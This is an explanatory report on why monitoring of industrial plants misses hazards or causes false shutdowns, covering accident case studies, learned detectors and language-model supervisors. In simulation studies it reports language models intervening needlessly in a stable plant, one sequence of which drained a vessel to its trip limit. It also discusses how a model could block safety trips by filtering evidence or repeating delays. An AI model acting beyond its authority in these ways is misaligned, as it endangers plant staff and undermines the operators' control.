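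The staff had two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the overflow. Petrol was arriving at 550 cubic metres an hour, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006). The level in the 6,000-cubic-metre tank should therefore have risen by about 9 percent of capacity every hour. Twenty minutes without any change would have been enough to expose the fault, with more than two hours left to stop the flow. The gauging system had a function that compared a tank's intended movement with its measured one and could raise an alarm, but the European Commission's Joint Research Centre notes that this function appears not to have been set up correctly for Tank 912.

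The staff also knew that the gauge was unreliable. It had stuck intermittently since a service in August, and Elliott (2016), in *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident*, counts 14 faults in three months. According to a diagram of the accident's causes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the staff had started timing the filling with alarm clocks. This check didn't depend on the gauge, but it required knowing the flow rate, and the staff had little control over the flow in two of the site's three pipelines.

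### Marshall: 17 hours of explanations

At 17:58 on 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline belonging to the Canadian company Enbridge burst at Marshall, Michigan, near the end of a planned shutdown. Pressure alarms appeared in the control room in Edmonton within seconds. By 18:03, software that compares the oil entering and leaving the line had raised its most serious leak alarm. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the report of the investigation by the US transport safety board (NTSB), reconstructs what the staff did next.

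The analyst responsible for the software attributed the alarm to column separation, a pocket of vapour in a pipe that is not completely full. This is usually harmless and often happens during shutdowns. But oil escaping through a rupture also leaves a void, which the software can show as column separation. The software's leak calculation also becomes unreliable when vapour is present, which gave the staff another reason to disregard the alarm. The alarm cleared when the flow stopped, as such alarms normally do, and the operators stopped worrying.

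They restarted the line at 04:04. Enbridge required staff to shut down a pipeline if they could not resolve such a problem within ten minutes, a rule that dated from a 1991 spill in Minnesota, when controllers had also mistaken a rupture for column separation. This time the shift lead used a draft procedure that allowed longer, and the pumps ran for about an hour. By the end, oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but a total of only 71,062 gallons had reached the terminal. Another company procedure called for a leak response when the difference between the oil pumped in and the oil delivered exceeded 10 percent.

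The operator wondered aloud whether the line was leaking. The analyst called the alarm "false", and a supervisor approved a second restart, which ran from 07:20 to 07:52. The two restarts released about 683,000 gallons, 81 percent of the 843,000 gallons (3.2 million litres) spilled.

After the next shift change, an operator reviewed the records and noticed the sharp pressure drop of the evening before. Residents had been calling the local emergency number about the smell since 21:25 that evening, but the calls had not reached Enbridge. A regional manager was still unconvinced, saying, "We haven't had any phone calls." At 11:17 a gas utility worker phoned to report oil in a creek, and the staff began closing valves a minute later. About 320 people reported symptoms, and by October 2011 the estimated cost of the response and clean-up was $767 million.

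The staff had enough information to question the analyst's explanation. Column separation is most common where a pipeline crosses high ground, but the land around Marshall is fairly flat. The line had produced three such alarms in the previous year, none near the rupture.

### Huntington Beach: eight shutdowns

Controllers of an underwater oil pipeline off Huntington Beach, California, responded to leak alarms by shutting the line down, but they kept restarting it. Two container ships had dragged their anchors across the pipeline in January 2021, and the damage slowly grew into a crack. The first leak alarm came at 16:10 on 1 October. Over the next 13 hours, the controllers shut down and restarted the line seven times while they looked for the cause. They shut it down for the last time at 06:04 the next morning, and two hours later a boat crew saw the oil. About 588 barrels (93,000 litres)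 had leaked, and the damage and clean-up cost an estimated $160 million.

The controllers had concluded that the alarms were false. The NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024) attributes this partly to poor training and partly to the conditions they faced. Water had built up in the line, and communication problems had been frequent. The leak-detection system was also showing the wrong location for the leak, which made a real leak easier to doubt.

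WorkBoat's *NTSB recommendations following 2021 oil leak off California coast* reports that eight leak alarms went off before the controllers shut down and isolated the line. Company procedure required both steps, and the NTSB found that taking them at the first alarm would have greatly reduced the spill.

### Missing warnings and dismissed warnings

At Texas City and Buncefield, the main level reading gave no sign of danger. To catch such hazards, a plant needs a second measurement that does not fail for the same reason, such as a flow balance. It needs this check even when the main reading is on target, because a controller can hide a drifting sensor by adjusting the process to keep the reading there.

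At Marshall and Huntington Beach, people dismissed the leak warnings they received. Another leak detector might only have given them one more alarm to explain. Deciding in advance who may overrule an alarm, and on what evidence, would have helped more. The same applies when software overrules alarms, for example by filtering out those that look like known nuisance alarms.

Real accidents can combine the two patterns. The crew at Texas City had a false level reading, but they also had an active high-level alarm and a pressure rise that they explained away.

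Earlier false alarms make controllers more likely to dismiss later ones, even when they aren't handling many at once. Richard Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert quoted in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, estimated that 99 in 100 leak alarms are false, which is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement. If it is roughly right, a controller who dismisses every leak alarm will be correct about 99 percent of the time, and each correct dismissal makes the next one easier. Few of the Marshall controllers had ever seen a rupture, but they were familiar with alarms from column separation, and the NTSB considered it natural for them to assume that was the cause.

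The high share of false alarms doesn't justify ignoring other evidence. With 99 false alarms for every real one, the odds of a leak are 1 to 99. Suppose a large gap between the oil pumped in and the oil received is ten times as likely with a leak as with a harmless cause. The odds become 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 percent. If missing pressure downstream is also ten times as likely with a leak, the odds rise to 100 to 99, or about even. The factors of ten are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the two signs are independent, which readings from the same pipe rarely are. But even a 9 percent chance of a leak is far too high to restart the pumps. The staff at Marshall attributed each new sign to column separation instead of treating it as further evidence of a leak.

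### What a learned detector could have done

As far as the investigation reports show, none of these sites used a learned detector, so we can only infer how one would have performed. To help, a detector would have had to interpret the readings better than the staff did, because speed was probably not the main problem. The staff at Texas City and Buncefield had hours to act, and at Marshall the first alarms came within seconds.

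At Texas City, a detector would have compared the level with the flows and pressure and judged whether the start-up looked normal. The data were good enough for this, even with the false outflow reading, but the training history was poor. The refinery had started the unit 19 times in five years, mostly in breach of the written procedure, and high levels were common. A detector trained on those start-ups might have scored a high, slowly falling level as ordinary. A fixed calculation of inflow minus outflow would not have depended on past start-ups.

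Buncefield would have been easier for a detector, which needed only the gauge's recent readings and the fact that the tank was filling, although a flow measurement would have made the check stronger. The detector would probably have correctly reported a stuck gauge. But the staff had already seen that fault many times, so the diagnosis would have prevented the overflow only if a person or an automatic rule had responded by stopping the flow of petrol.

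At Marshall, a detector would have decided what the alarm meant in place of the analyst. Enbridge's systems held pressure, volume and elevation data for the route. But if engineers had trained the detector on past alarms labeled with the causes analysts had recorded, the training data would have contained many column separations and hardly any ruptures. Unless the engineers had added simulated ruptures, the detector could easily have repeated the analyst's mistake. Bad inputs could also have caused errors. During the first restart, the existing software was using pressure readings from a closed-off pumping station, and these did not match conditions in the pipeline.

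Huntington Beach is the weakest case for adding a detector, because the existing system had already found the leak. The pipeline operator might instead have used a learned model to screen out false alarms. If the model's training data contained few examples of water building up in the line, it too could have misjudged these alarms. If it had suppressed them, the controllers would have had less reason to stop the pumps even once, and the oil might have kept flowing until someone saw it on the water.

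## How learned models misread unusual sensor data

A learned detector can give a misleading score even when its software works as designed, because the score depends on the training data. Some of the resulting errors shut down healthy plants, some leave hazards unaddressed, and several can do either.

Many detectors are *autoencoders*, neural networks that compress a set of readings into fewer numbers and then rebuild the readings from them. Engineers train the network on normal data until the rebuilt values closely match the originals. In service, the anomaly score is the sum of the squared differences between measured and rebuilt values. The method relies on the network rebuilding abnormal readings badly.

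### Abnormal readings that the model rebuilds perfectly

Two level sensors on one vessel are enough to break that assumption. In normal operation both read close to 50 percent. The level itself varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, which moves both readings together, and each sensor adds its own noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Because the readings nearly always agree, the simplest model compresses them to their average, m, and rebuilds both sensors from it. For readings a and b, the squared residual is then:

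(a − m)² + (b − m)² = (a − b)² ÷ 2

The score depends only on how much the sensors disagree, and it averages 0.25 in normal operation. A different score measures how far the sensors' average reading lies from 50. That average reading has a standard deviation of √(2² + 0.5² ÷ 2), or about 2.03 points.

| Readings | What is happening | Rebuilt values | Squared residual | Distance of the average from normal |
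|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 and 50 | Normal operation | 50.5 and 50.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 standard deviations |
| 60 and 50 | Level at 60, second sensor stuck | 55 and 55 | 50 | 2.5 standard deviations |
| 95 and 95 | Overfilling, both sensors correct | 95 and 95 | 0 | 22 standard deviations |

At 95 percent the vessel is close to overflowing, yet the squared residual is lower than on almost any normal day. The stuck sensor at 60 percent produces a residual 200 times the normal average. A detector that uses only the residual therefore misses the overfill hazard and flags the stuck sensor, which causes a false shutdown if a high score trips the plant.

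A fixed trip at 90 percent would still catch this overfill, unless the engineers had replaced it with the detector. But in a detector with fifty inputs, readings can move together in many combinations, and most of those combinations have no fixed limit.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that linear models in general have this problem. Principal component analysis describes data using the few combinations of variables that vary most. For the two sensors, it finds the diagonal line on which both readings are equal. It rebuilds any point by moving it to the nearest place on that line, so a point already on the line stays unchanged, however far it is from the training data. A fully trained linear autoencoder learns the same line, so it has the same weakness.

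Most modern networks are not linear, but many use ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Beyond the edge of the training data, few of these units switch on or off, so the network can behave like a linear one there. In experiments with small artificial data sets, Bouman and Heskes found areas well outside the training data where the network rebuilt points more accurately than much of the normal data. They also trained a network on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, then constructed an image that resembled none of them. The network rebuilt this image with an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on a normal image was 8.47.

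Bouman and Heskes did not find these failures every time they looked. The result depended on the network's random starting values and on which digits they chose as normal. Images also differ from plant data in many ways. Still, good results on normal data don't show whether a particular detector has these failures, so Bouman and Heskes recommend deliberately searching for them before relying on the detector.

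### New products, start-ups and the pooled model

Healthy but unfamiliar operation causes the opposite error. Suppose the example column's detector learned only from data on the usual product, and the plant switches to a heavier one. Temperatures, flows and pressures settle at new values. Every sensor is correct and nothing is dangerous, but the score rises because the combination is new. If a high score closes the feed valve, the result is a false shutdown.

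Start-up is harder still, because nearly every reading differs from normal at once. *Topological Data Analysis for High-Dimensional Dynamic Process Monitoring* (2026) applied an autoencoder to data from an olefins plant, which makes raw materials for plastics. The reconstruction error rose most during the shutdown and start-up, while four of the six marked events produced little or no signal. A threshold low enough to catch those four would also have flagged the start-up.

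One remedy is to train on every product the plant makes, but a single model trained this way accepts each product's readings even when the plant is supposed to be making something else. Most reconstruction-based detectors already pool all their training data into a single model of normal behaviour, according to *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026).

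*Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (Islam and Carden, 2026) measured the effect on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used since the 1990s to test control and fault detection. The study used three operating modes, which yield products G and H in mass ratios of 50:50, 90:10, and 10:90. Islam and Carden trained one autoencoder on normal data from all three modes and a separate autoencoder on each mode. Every autoencoder compressed 52 variables to 32 numbers and flagged a sample if its reconstruction error exceeded that of 95 percent of normal samples.

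On 28 types of simulated process fault, the separate models did only slightly better than the pooled model, and neither did well enough to justify an automatic trip. The separate models scored a faulty sample higher than a normal one 72 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the pooled model and 50 percent for guessing.

The pooled and separate models differed far more when the plant changed product and nobody told the monitoring system. When production changed from the even mixture to mostly H, the pooled model flagged only 2 of 9 runs, while the separate models flagged all 9, with errors above 10,000. Islam and Carden call the pooled model's failure a blind spot. They report in their abstract that it missed 77.8 percent of the scenarios, but that figure is for the worst product change alone.

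The simulated plant had no faults in these runs. Islam and Carden used the unannounced change to stand in for a cyberattack that pushes the plant into the wrong state, and the separate models are clearly better at detecting that. But they flag the change 100 percent of the time, so if it is legitimate and an operator forgets to update the product setting, every one of those detections is a false alarm. A plant that replaces a pooled model with separate ones misses fewer hazards but gains a new source of false shutdowns, which it can control only by keeping the product setting correct.

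An experiment by Bouman and Heskes may help explain why pooling creates the blind spot. When they trained a network on two separate clusters of points, it also accurately reconstructed some points between the clusters. In a plant, a point between the clusters for two products could be a changeover that has stopped halfway, with the wrong mixture in the vessel.

### When the wrong sensor gets the blame

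Detectors often rank the sensors by their share of the residual to show technicians where to look. With readings of 60 and 50, the two-sensor model rebuilds both as 55. Both sensors have an error of 5 points, so the ranking doesn't show which one is stuck. Engineers call this smearing. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) explains that it happens because the model predicts each sensor from a combination of all the others, so one bad input distorts the predictions for healthy sensors.

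The healthy sensor can even come out worse than the faulty one. Suppose a linear model has learned that the flow out of the column changes by 2 units whenever the outlet valve moves by 1. The flow meter then develops a fault and reads 10 units too high, while the valve stays where it was. The nearest combination that fits the learned relationship has the flow up by 8 and the valve up by 4:

- error assigned to the faulty flow meter: 10 − 8 = 2
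- error assigned to the healthy valve position: 0 − 4 = −4

The technician goes to inspect the valve. Scaling both signals to the same spread would produce a tie in this small example, but it does not solve the problem in a model with dozens of variables that are related to different degrees.

*PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) notes that the traditional ranking is not guaranteed to identify the faulty sensor, even when only one has failed. A better method calculates, for each sensor, how much of the total error would disappear if that sensor's reading were corrected. When only one sensor is faulty, this method never ranks a healthy sensor above it. The two can still tie if the only readings come from a flow meter and a valve, because correcting either reading makes the pair consistent. A third related measurement is then needed to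 identify the faulty one.

Real upsets spread through a plant in a similar way. A blocked cooling line may first show up as high pressure two vessels downstream. *Knowledge-Graph-Guided Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Explainable Root Cause Analysis in Automotive HiL Validation* (2026) reports that earlier work on the Tennessee Eastman process found that the variables that deviated most were often symptoms, not causes.

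Blaming the wrong sensor can cause either a missed hazard or a false shutdown. If staff take a working level transmitter out of service and leave a faulty one in, the outcome depends on how the safety system uses the remaining two. If both must vote for a trip, a transmitter stuck at 50 blocks the trip even when the hazard is real. If one vote is enough, a transmitter stuck at 95 shuts down a column that is running normally.

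Some diagnostic systems combine several tests, each covering part of the plant, rather than using a simple ranking. Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, warn that this approach is very sensitive to false alarms. Suppose one test responds to faults in parts A and B, and another to faults in B and C. A fault in C sets off the second test. If the first test gives a false alarm at the same time, the system rules out C and identifies B, which is healthy, because only a fault in B could explain both alarms on its own. Mohammadi and colleagues add that a diagnosis is unreliable when conditions differ from the model's training data, so their system withholds its diagnosis in that case.

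### Feedback that hides drift

The errors so far arise inside the model. A control loop can also remove the evidence before it reaches the model. Suppose the column's controller follows a single level transmitter, which starts to drift low by one point a day. The controller keeps the reading at its target of 50 by letting more liquid build up:

true level = 50 + drift

| Day | Reading | True level |
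|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 50 | 60 |
| 25 | 50 | 75, where the alarm should sound |
| 40 | 50 | 90, where the column should trip |

A detector that has learned to expect a level reading near 50 will not flag anything, and an alarm and a trip that depend on the same transmitter will not respond either. If the transmitter drifts high instead, the hazard is also missed. The controller slowly drains the column, and after 40 days only 10 percent is left to keep the outlet pump from running dry.

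The real controller in the example uses the middle of three readings, so one drifting transmitter could not cause an error this large. A gradual change in the liquid's density would shift all three readings the same way, though probably by much less than 40 points.

A flow balance would have exposed the stuck gauge at Buncefield, but it is little help with a drift this slow. At its fastest, the column's level rises by 2 points a minute, or 2,880 points a day. A drift of one point a day requires an imbalance between inflow and outflow 2,880 times smaller, which ordinary flow meters cannot detect. Only a level measurement that does not share the transmitter's fault would reveal the drift.

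When no controller is hiding it, drift appears as a trend, but one signal cannot reveal its cause. Klymenko (2026) proves this in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*. A reading is the sum of the true value, the instrument's error and random noise, so adding a slow ramp to the true value produces exactly the same readings as adding it to the instrument's error. If the ramp is slow enough for the real process to follow, no model, learned or otherwise, can separate the two from that signal alone.

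Klymenko then tested a set of conventional detectors, combined by fixed rules, on 2,942 simulated events. Using one signal, the detectors found 207 sensor drifts but attributed only 2 to the sensor and 176 to the process. With a second signal that measured how fast the true value was changing, they correctly attributed 198 of the 213 drifts they detected. Sudden jumps were easier to attribute correctly, because a large enough jump is faster than the process can change.

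The second signal in this test had random noise but no lasting error of its own, which favours the method. The drifts were also fast. Even the slowest would have amounted to 36 centimetres an hour in the simulated tank, compared with 3 centimetres a day for a drift of one point a day in the example column.

The speed test for jumps can cause a missed hazard. When Klymenko added artificial events to recordings from a real water-circulation rig, the background sometimes moved faster than the limit the test assumed. As a result, the detectors misclassified 24 of 112 genuine level shifts as instrument faults. An operator who trusted that diagnosis would have called a technician while the process kept changing.

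### Retraining that absorbs drift

Suppose the plant can detect the drift with a soft sensor, which estimates the column's level from temperatures and pressures that do not depend on the transmitter. As the true level rises and the transmitter's reading stays at 50, the residual between the estimate and the reading grows by one point a day. With an alarm limit of 12 points, the alarm would go off on day 12.

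Engineers might retrain the soft sensor every week, using the transmitter's readings from the past seven days as the correct answers. Each time, the model learns that week's average error, which is 3.5 points behind the current error. Over the next seven days the residual grows from 3.5 to 10.5 points before the next retraining reduces it again, so it never reaches 12. The true level can climb to 90 while the model passes every weekly check against the transmitter.

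Autoencoders have a similar weakness. Earlier studies reviewed by Bouman and Heskes found that these networks readily learn to reconstruct anomalies in their training data and then no longer flag them. If a plant automatically retrains its model on recent data and counts every day without an alarm as normal, the model can learn to treat a slowly developing fault as normal.

The main result is a missed hazard, but repairing the transmitter can also cause a false shutdown if the anomaly score can trip the column. The model has learned the old error, so the score jumps when the reading is corrected.

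Plants need to update their models because catalysts age and equipment wears. Islam and Carden propose, as future work, models that keep adapting to these slow changes. But an ageing catalyst and a drifting transmitter can produce the same gradual trend, so a model that adapts to one will also adapt to the other unless someone confirms the cause with an independent measurement before the new data enter the training set.

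### Clipping, smoothing and filling in values

Software usually cleans the readings before a model receives them, and each kind of cleaning can remove a sign of danger.

*Clipping* replaces values outside an expected range with the nearest limit, so that one absurd reading cannot distort the model's output. If the limits are 40 and 60, two correct readings of 95 both become 60, and their average is about 5 standard deviations from normal instead of 22. That may still raise an alarm, but the deviation stays at 5 as the level climbs from 60 to 95, so the process upset seems to have stopped growing.

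*Smoothing* combines recent readings to reduce noise, but it also delays the detection of real changes. If the column's software averages the last 20 readings, taken every 30 seconds, the average runs 4.75 minutes behind a steadily rising level. If the level rises 2 points a minute, the average is 9.5 points too low. It reaches the trip limit of 90 when the true level is 99.5, and damage begins at 100. Heavy smoothing can therefore cause a missed hazard, although light smoothing prevents some false shutdowns by removing spikes.

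*Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) tested a controller in a simulated building whose sensors drifted and lost data. The controller acted every 15 minutes, and a filter that took the median of three samples gave it about 30 minutes of memory. With its full set of fault-handling steps, including the filter, the controller matched the decisions of a reference controller with perfect information less often than one using the raw readings did. The physical results stayed close to the reference, so the wrong decisions did little harm. Such decisions are more likely to do harm in a column that can overfill within half an hour.

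*Filling in* means replacing missing values, and the replacement largely determines which error follows. If one of two level sensors drops out and the software substitutes a zero, the readings become 50 and 0, and the squared residual jumps to 1,250. The Hatch nuclear plant shut down in much the same way. If the software repeats the last good value instead, both sensors can fail during an overfill and still show 50. A detector can even rate a frozen signal as more normal than a healthy one.

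Coarse rounding can make a healthy sensor look stuck. Two of the eight signals in Klymenko's recordings were rounded so coarsely that healthy readings often repeated exactly. A check for stuck values would have raised constant false alarms on those two signals, so the method switched it off for them. Across all eight signals, the method detected 62.5 percent of stuck values, down from 99.6 percent in the simulations.

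### Learned controllers with faulty readings

A detector's mistake passes through an alarm or a trip before it affects the plant, but a learned controller acts on bad readings directly. The early results from the Fadhili gas plant do not cover this case. *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control under Unknown Perturbations*, a 2025 study, tested it in another field by giving faulty gyroscope readings to a satellite controller trained by reinforcement learning.

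The controller coped with random noise of 0.1 degrees per second, but the same amount of training was not enough for it to handle a constant error. The researchers attribute this to the small number of different errors it met during training. It also struggled with drift, and only worked once they had reduced the drift setting to 0.0001 degrees per second. That figure is not directly comparable with the noise figure, because drift accumulates. It makes sense that noise was easier to handle, since random errors partly cancel over time, while a constant or growing error keeps pushing the controller in the same direction.

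A plant differs from a satellite in speed, sensors and safety systems, so the satellite figures do not apply to it. The results still suggest that a company should test a learned controller with offsets and drift separately, and not treat good performance with noisy data as proof that it can handle faulty sensors.

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) feeds noisy, drifting, stuck and missing readings to forecasting models, one fault at a time, and compares the forecasts with what happened next. This isolates the effect of each fault on the forecast. But the benchmark deliberately leaves out closed-loop effects, so, like other tests on recorded data, it cannot reproduce what happens when a controller adjusts the plant to match a bad reading.

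### Language models as diagnosticians

Language models have broader knowledge of plants than a detector trained on one column, and they can process maintenance notes as well as numbers. Experiments in 2026 tested whether these abilities help them interpret abnormal readings.

Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, gave 260 simulated incidents to four small, older models that run on a single graphics card. Each model had to decide whether the process had changed, the instrument had failed, or something had corrupted the data on the way. Klymenko's conventional detectors were right in 90 percent of the incidents. The language models were right in 47 to 59 percent when they received the detectors' evidence without the verdict, and in 5 to 41 percent when they received only the raw readings:

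| Correct answers | Process changes (of 60) | Instrument faults (of 100) | Corrupted data (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional detectors | 54 | 80 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), raw readings | 0 | 98 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), raw readings | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| Mistral (7B), raw readings | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B), raw readings | 55 | 43 | 9 |

Llama and the smaller Qwen model attributed unusual readings to instrument faults almost every time. They misdiagnosed every real process change, which in a plant would lead to missed hazards. Their near-perfect results on instrument faults therefore don't show that they can tell the two causes apart. Mistral mostly answered that it could not tell, which is less misleading but gives an operator little to act on.

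Klymenko recommends leaving the decision to the detectors and using the language model only to explain it. This prevents the language model from changing the decision, but it does not correct the detectors' errors. In the 26 incidents where the detectors were wrong, every explanation that passed the system's checks fluently repeated the wrong cause.

Larger and newer models did better on a different task. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) tested seven of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, divided equally between normal operation and five faults. Each model first diagnosed the run from a numerical summary of the plant's 52 variables. It then received the same summary with the answer of a specialist, a simple statistical model trained on earlier runs.

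The language models averaged 64.7 percent correct alone and 77.4 percent when given the specialist's answer. The specialist alone scored 83.3 percent, so adding a language model made the final diagnosis less accurate on average. Choosing the right answer whenever either source had it would have scored 92.8 percent.

Most of the loss came from cases where the language model did not adopt the specialist's correct answer. In 295 cases the specialist was right and the language model was wrong at first, and the final answer was still wrong in 140 of them. In another 99 cases the language model was right at first and the specialist was wrong. The language model switched to a wrong answer in 15 of these, and 14 of the 15 were healthy runs in which it copied the specialist's false alarm.

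The specialist's overall accuracy obscures its high rate of false alarms. It made 25 mistakes, 14 of them on the 25 normal runs, so it would have stopped more than half of the normal runs if its diagnoses had triggered trips. The language models often kept a correct first answer despite these false alarms, so they gave some protection against false shutdowns even though they lowered the overall score.

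Individual models handled advice very differently. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97 percent of the specialist's valid corrections but kept only a quarter of its own correct answers when the specialist disagreed. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all of its correct answers but accepted none of the corrections. Telling the models not to defer automatically to either source reduced copied errors, including false alarms, from 15 to 6 but raised missed corrections from 140 to 161.

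Kim chose a specialist that made enough mistakes for the two sources to disagree, so the gap may be smaller with a better specialist. The main test also used low reasoning effort. In a further test of four of the models, higher effort improved their unaided diagnoses by about 5 points but did not clearly improve the combined result.

Giving a model authority to act adds another source of error. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) let language models supervise the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. The models could change the targets of ordinary controllers, switch on prepared control functions, run approved procedures or do nothing. Three models, one of them tested at two levels of reasoning effort, supervised 156 runs of 48 hours each.

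In 60 of these runs, the plant would have stayed within its limits without intervention, so the right decision was to do nothing. The models intervened in 40 of them. Most of these actions did not trip the plant, but one series by GLM-5.2 did. The model responded to a harmless variation in the feed with five actions over about six hours, which made the plant's liquid levels swing and eventually drained one vessel to its trip limit. The trip was correct because the model's misreading had led to a level that really was too low.

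Two other runs ended in a trip. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort mistook a feed problem for a sticking valve. In the other, GLM-5.2 diagnosed the problem correctly, then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed that had not happened. A check simulated each proposed action six hours ahead, but it tested the actions one at a time, so it could not rule out a harmful sequence.

With basic control alone, the plant shut down in 15 of 39 runs, and three of the four model set-ups reduced that to one or none. But a complete conventional control system had no shutdowns and no needless interventions, and the plant made more product with it than with any of the models.

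Alhazmi's test had no faulty sensors, and the models could consult a simulator that started from the plant's exact state and included the disturbance, so bad data cannot explain the 40 needless interventions. In a real plant, drifting transmitters and an imperfect simulator would add further causes of needless intervention.

### From experiments to accidents

These studies show how learned models can misread a plant, but not how often such errors have caused accidents or false shutdowns in industry. The accidents and blackouts described earlier do not show this either, because none is known to have involved a learned model. Islam and Carden cite attacks on a German steel mill in 2014 and on a petrochemical plant's safety controllers in 2017, but they do so to argue for better monitoring, not as examples of a learned model misreading data.

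Even a thorough investigation could miss a model's part in an accident. If the plant stores only cleaned data, investigators cannot see what clipping or smoothing removed, and if it has since retrained the model, they need the old version to reproduce the original score. A false shutdown that injures nobody may never lead to a public investigation, so accident reports alone would probably undercount false shutdowns.

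## Deciding how much authority a model should have

A learned model that misreads the column's level does little harm if it can only write to a log, but far more if it can close the feed valve or hold it open. Before anyone tunes the model, the company installing it should decide which of these actions to allow, because an error rate that is acceptable when the model only advises may be intolerable when it can trigger a shutdown.

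### Five levels of authority

| Authority | On the example column | How it could cause a false shutdown | How it could cause a missed hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise an operator | Suggests that a transmitter has failed | The operator trips a healthy column on bad advice | The operator trusts the advice and ignores a real rise |
| Adjust targets within limits | Moves the level target between 40 and 60 percent | Rarely, if the limits are sound | Runs the column closer to its limits, which leaves less time to respond |
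| Control directly | Moves the feed and outlet valves | Shuts off the feed because of a bad reading | Keeps filling the column because of a bad reading |
| Request a trip | Closes the feed valve on a high anomaly score | Scores a healthy column as abnormal | Only indirectly, if staff rely on it and neglect other protection |
| Block or delay a trip | Overrules the level transmitters | Not directly | Holds the feed valve open during a real overfill |

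Mistakes are easiest to correct when the model only advises. The operator can compare its suggestions with other readings, and the company can switch it off without changing how the plant runs. But in joint guidance from December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies warn that staff can come to depend on AI, overlook problems it misses and lose the skill of running equipment by hand.

A model that adjusts targets, which engineers call setpoints, can save energy every day while an ordinary controller still moves the valve. But if the model raises the level target from 50 to 60 percent, the fastest possible fill reaches the trip in 15 minutes instead of 20, so engineers have to check the whole range of targets the model may set. They should also limit the total change over several hours, because a series of individually checked actions can still drain a vessel, as one did in Alhazmi's simulation.

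Direct control lets a model coordinate many valves and react within seconds, and the early savings at the Fadhili gas plant show why this is attractive. Those savings accumulate daily, whereas the example column needs its trip once in ten years. This difference may be why the documented deployments are mostly advisers and controllers. A fixed trip can still protect a plant from a bad learned controller if the controller cannot change the trip or its readings.

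A model with authority to request a trip can act on a dangerous combination of readings for which nobody has set a limit, and it can act faster than an operator. Where a full stop is costly, the company can allow the model to request only a smaller action, such as reducing the feed.

False shutdowns are also dangerous, which is the argument for letting a model block a trip. At start-up, for example, cold liquid can cause a false shutdown because its density introduces an error into the level calculation. A model that recognised this error could block the trip, but engineers can get the same benefit by correcting the calculation for temperature with a fixed formula that they can test in advance.

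### Adding a trip and preventing one

Permission to add a trip is different from permission to prevent one, though they can look like two settings of the same software. A calculation for the column, using invented numbers, shows how different they are. Suppose the safety system fails on one demand in 100 and causes a false shutdown once in 20 years. The detector misses one overfill in ten, makes one false trip a year, and recognises nine in ten of the safety system's false trips. All these errors are independent.

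If either of them can trip the column, an overfill goes unanswered only when both fail:

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

If both must agree, one failure is enough to prevent the trip:

1 − (0.99 × 0.9) = 0.109

With one real threat of overfilling every ten years, the results are:

| Arrangement | Overfills without a trip | False shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Safety system alone | One in 1,000 years | One in 20 years |
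| Either can trip | One in 10,000 years | About one a year |
| Both must agree | One in 92 years | One in 200 years |

A detector that can only add trips does not weaken the existing protection, though its false trips reduce production. In this example, letting the detector block trips makes the protection about eleven times worse, even though it is right nine times in ten.

At $205,000 for each false shutdown, blocking saves the company only about $9,200 a year and leads to roughly one extra unanswered overfill per century. Blocking therefore loses money if an overfill costs more than about $930,000. The column would lose that much in production during a stoppage of less than three days, before counting any injuries.

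Adding a trip probably helps less than the table indicates, because the detector reads the same three transmitters as the safety system, and a wrong density setting could cause errors in both.

Engineers can correct a model soon after its first false trip, but a detector that would wrongly block a trip can run for ten years before a real overfill reveals the fault.

A delay is milder than a block if it has a firm end. The column takes at least five minutes to rise from the trip limit to the level where damage starts, so a one-minute delay uses at most 2 of the 10 points available. The timer should run in the safety system, where the model cannot restart it. Otherwise the model could block the trip by repeating short delays, much as the pipeline staff at Marshall stretched a ten-minute limit to about an hour of pumping.

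Some models can block a trip even though nobody has explicitly authorized them to. A model can do this by filtering out evidence of an overfill before the readings reach the safety system, by declaring a transmitter faulty and taking it out of the vote, or by raising the trip limit during start-up. Before approving a model, engineers should trace every signal it can change and check whether a wrong value could stop the feed valve from closing.

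### The joint guidance of December 2025

The nine agencies are most definite about language models, which they write "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, because such a model can give a plausible but false answer to the people making decisions. The agencies cite no experiment for this judgement. The later simulations by Kim and Alhazmi support it, since the language models in them often rejected correct diagnoses or intervened when the plant needed no help.

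The warning does not rule out a language model as an adviser, and it does not mention small learned detectors by name. The agencies describe predictive models as typical of the levels closest to the equipment, and note that some modern controllers already run small trained models to detect anomalies or keep equipment in a known safe state. But they also say that AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently.

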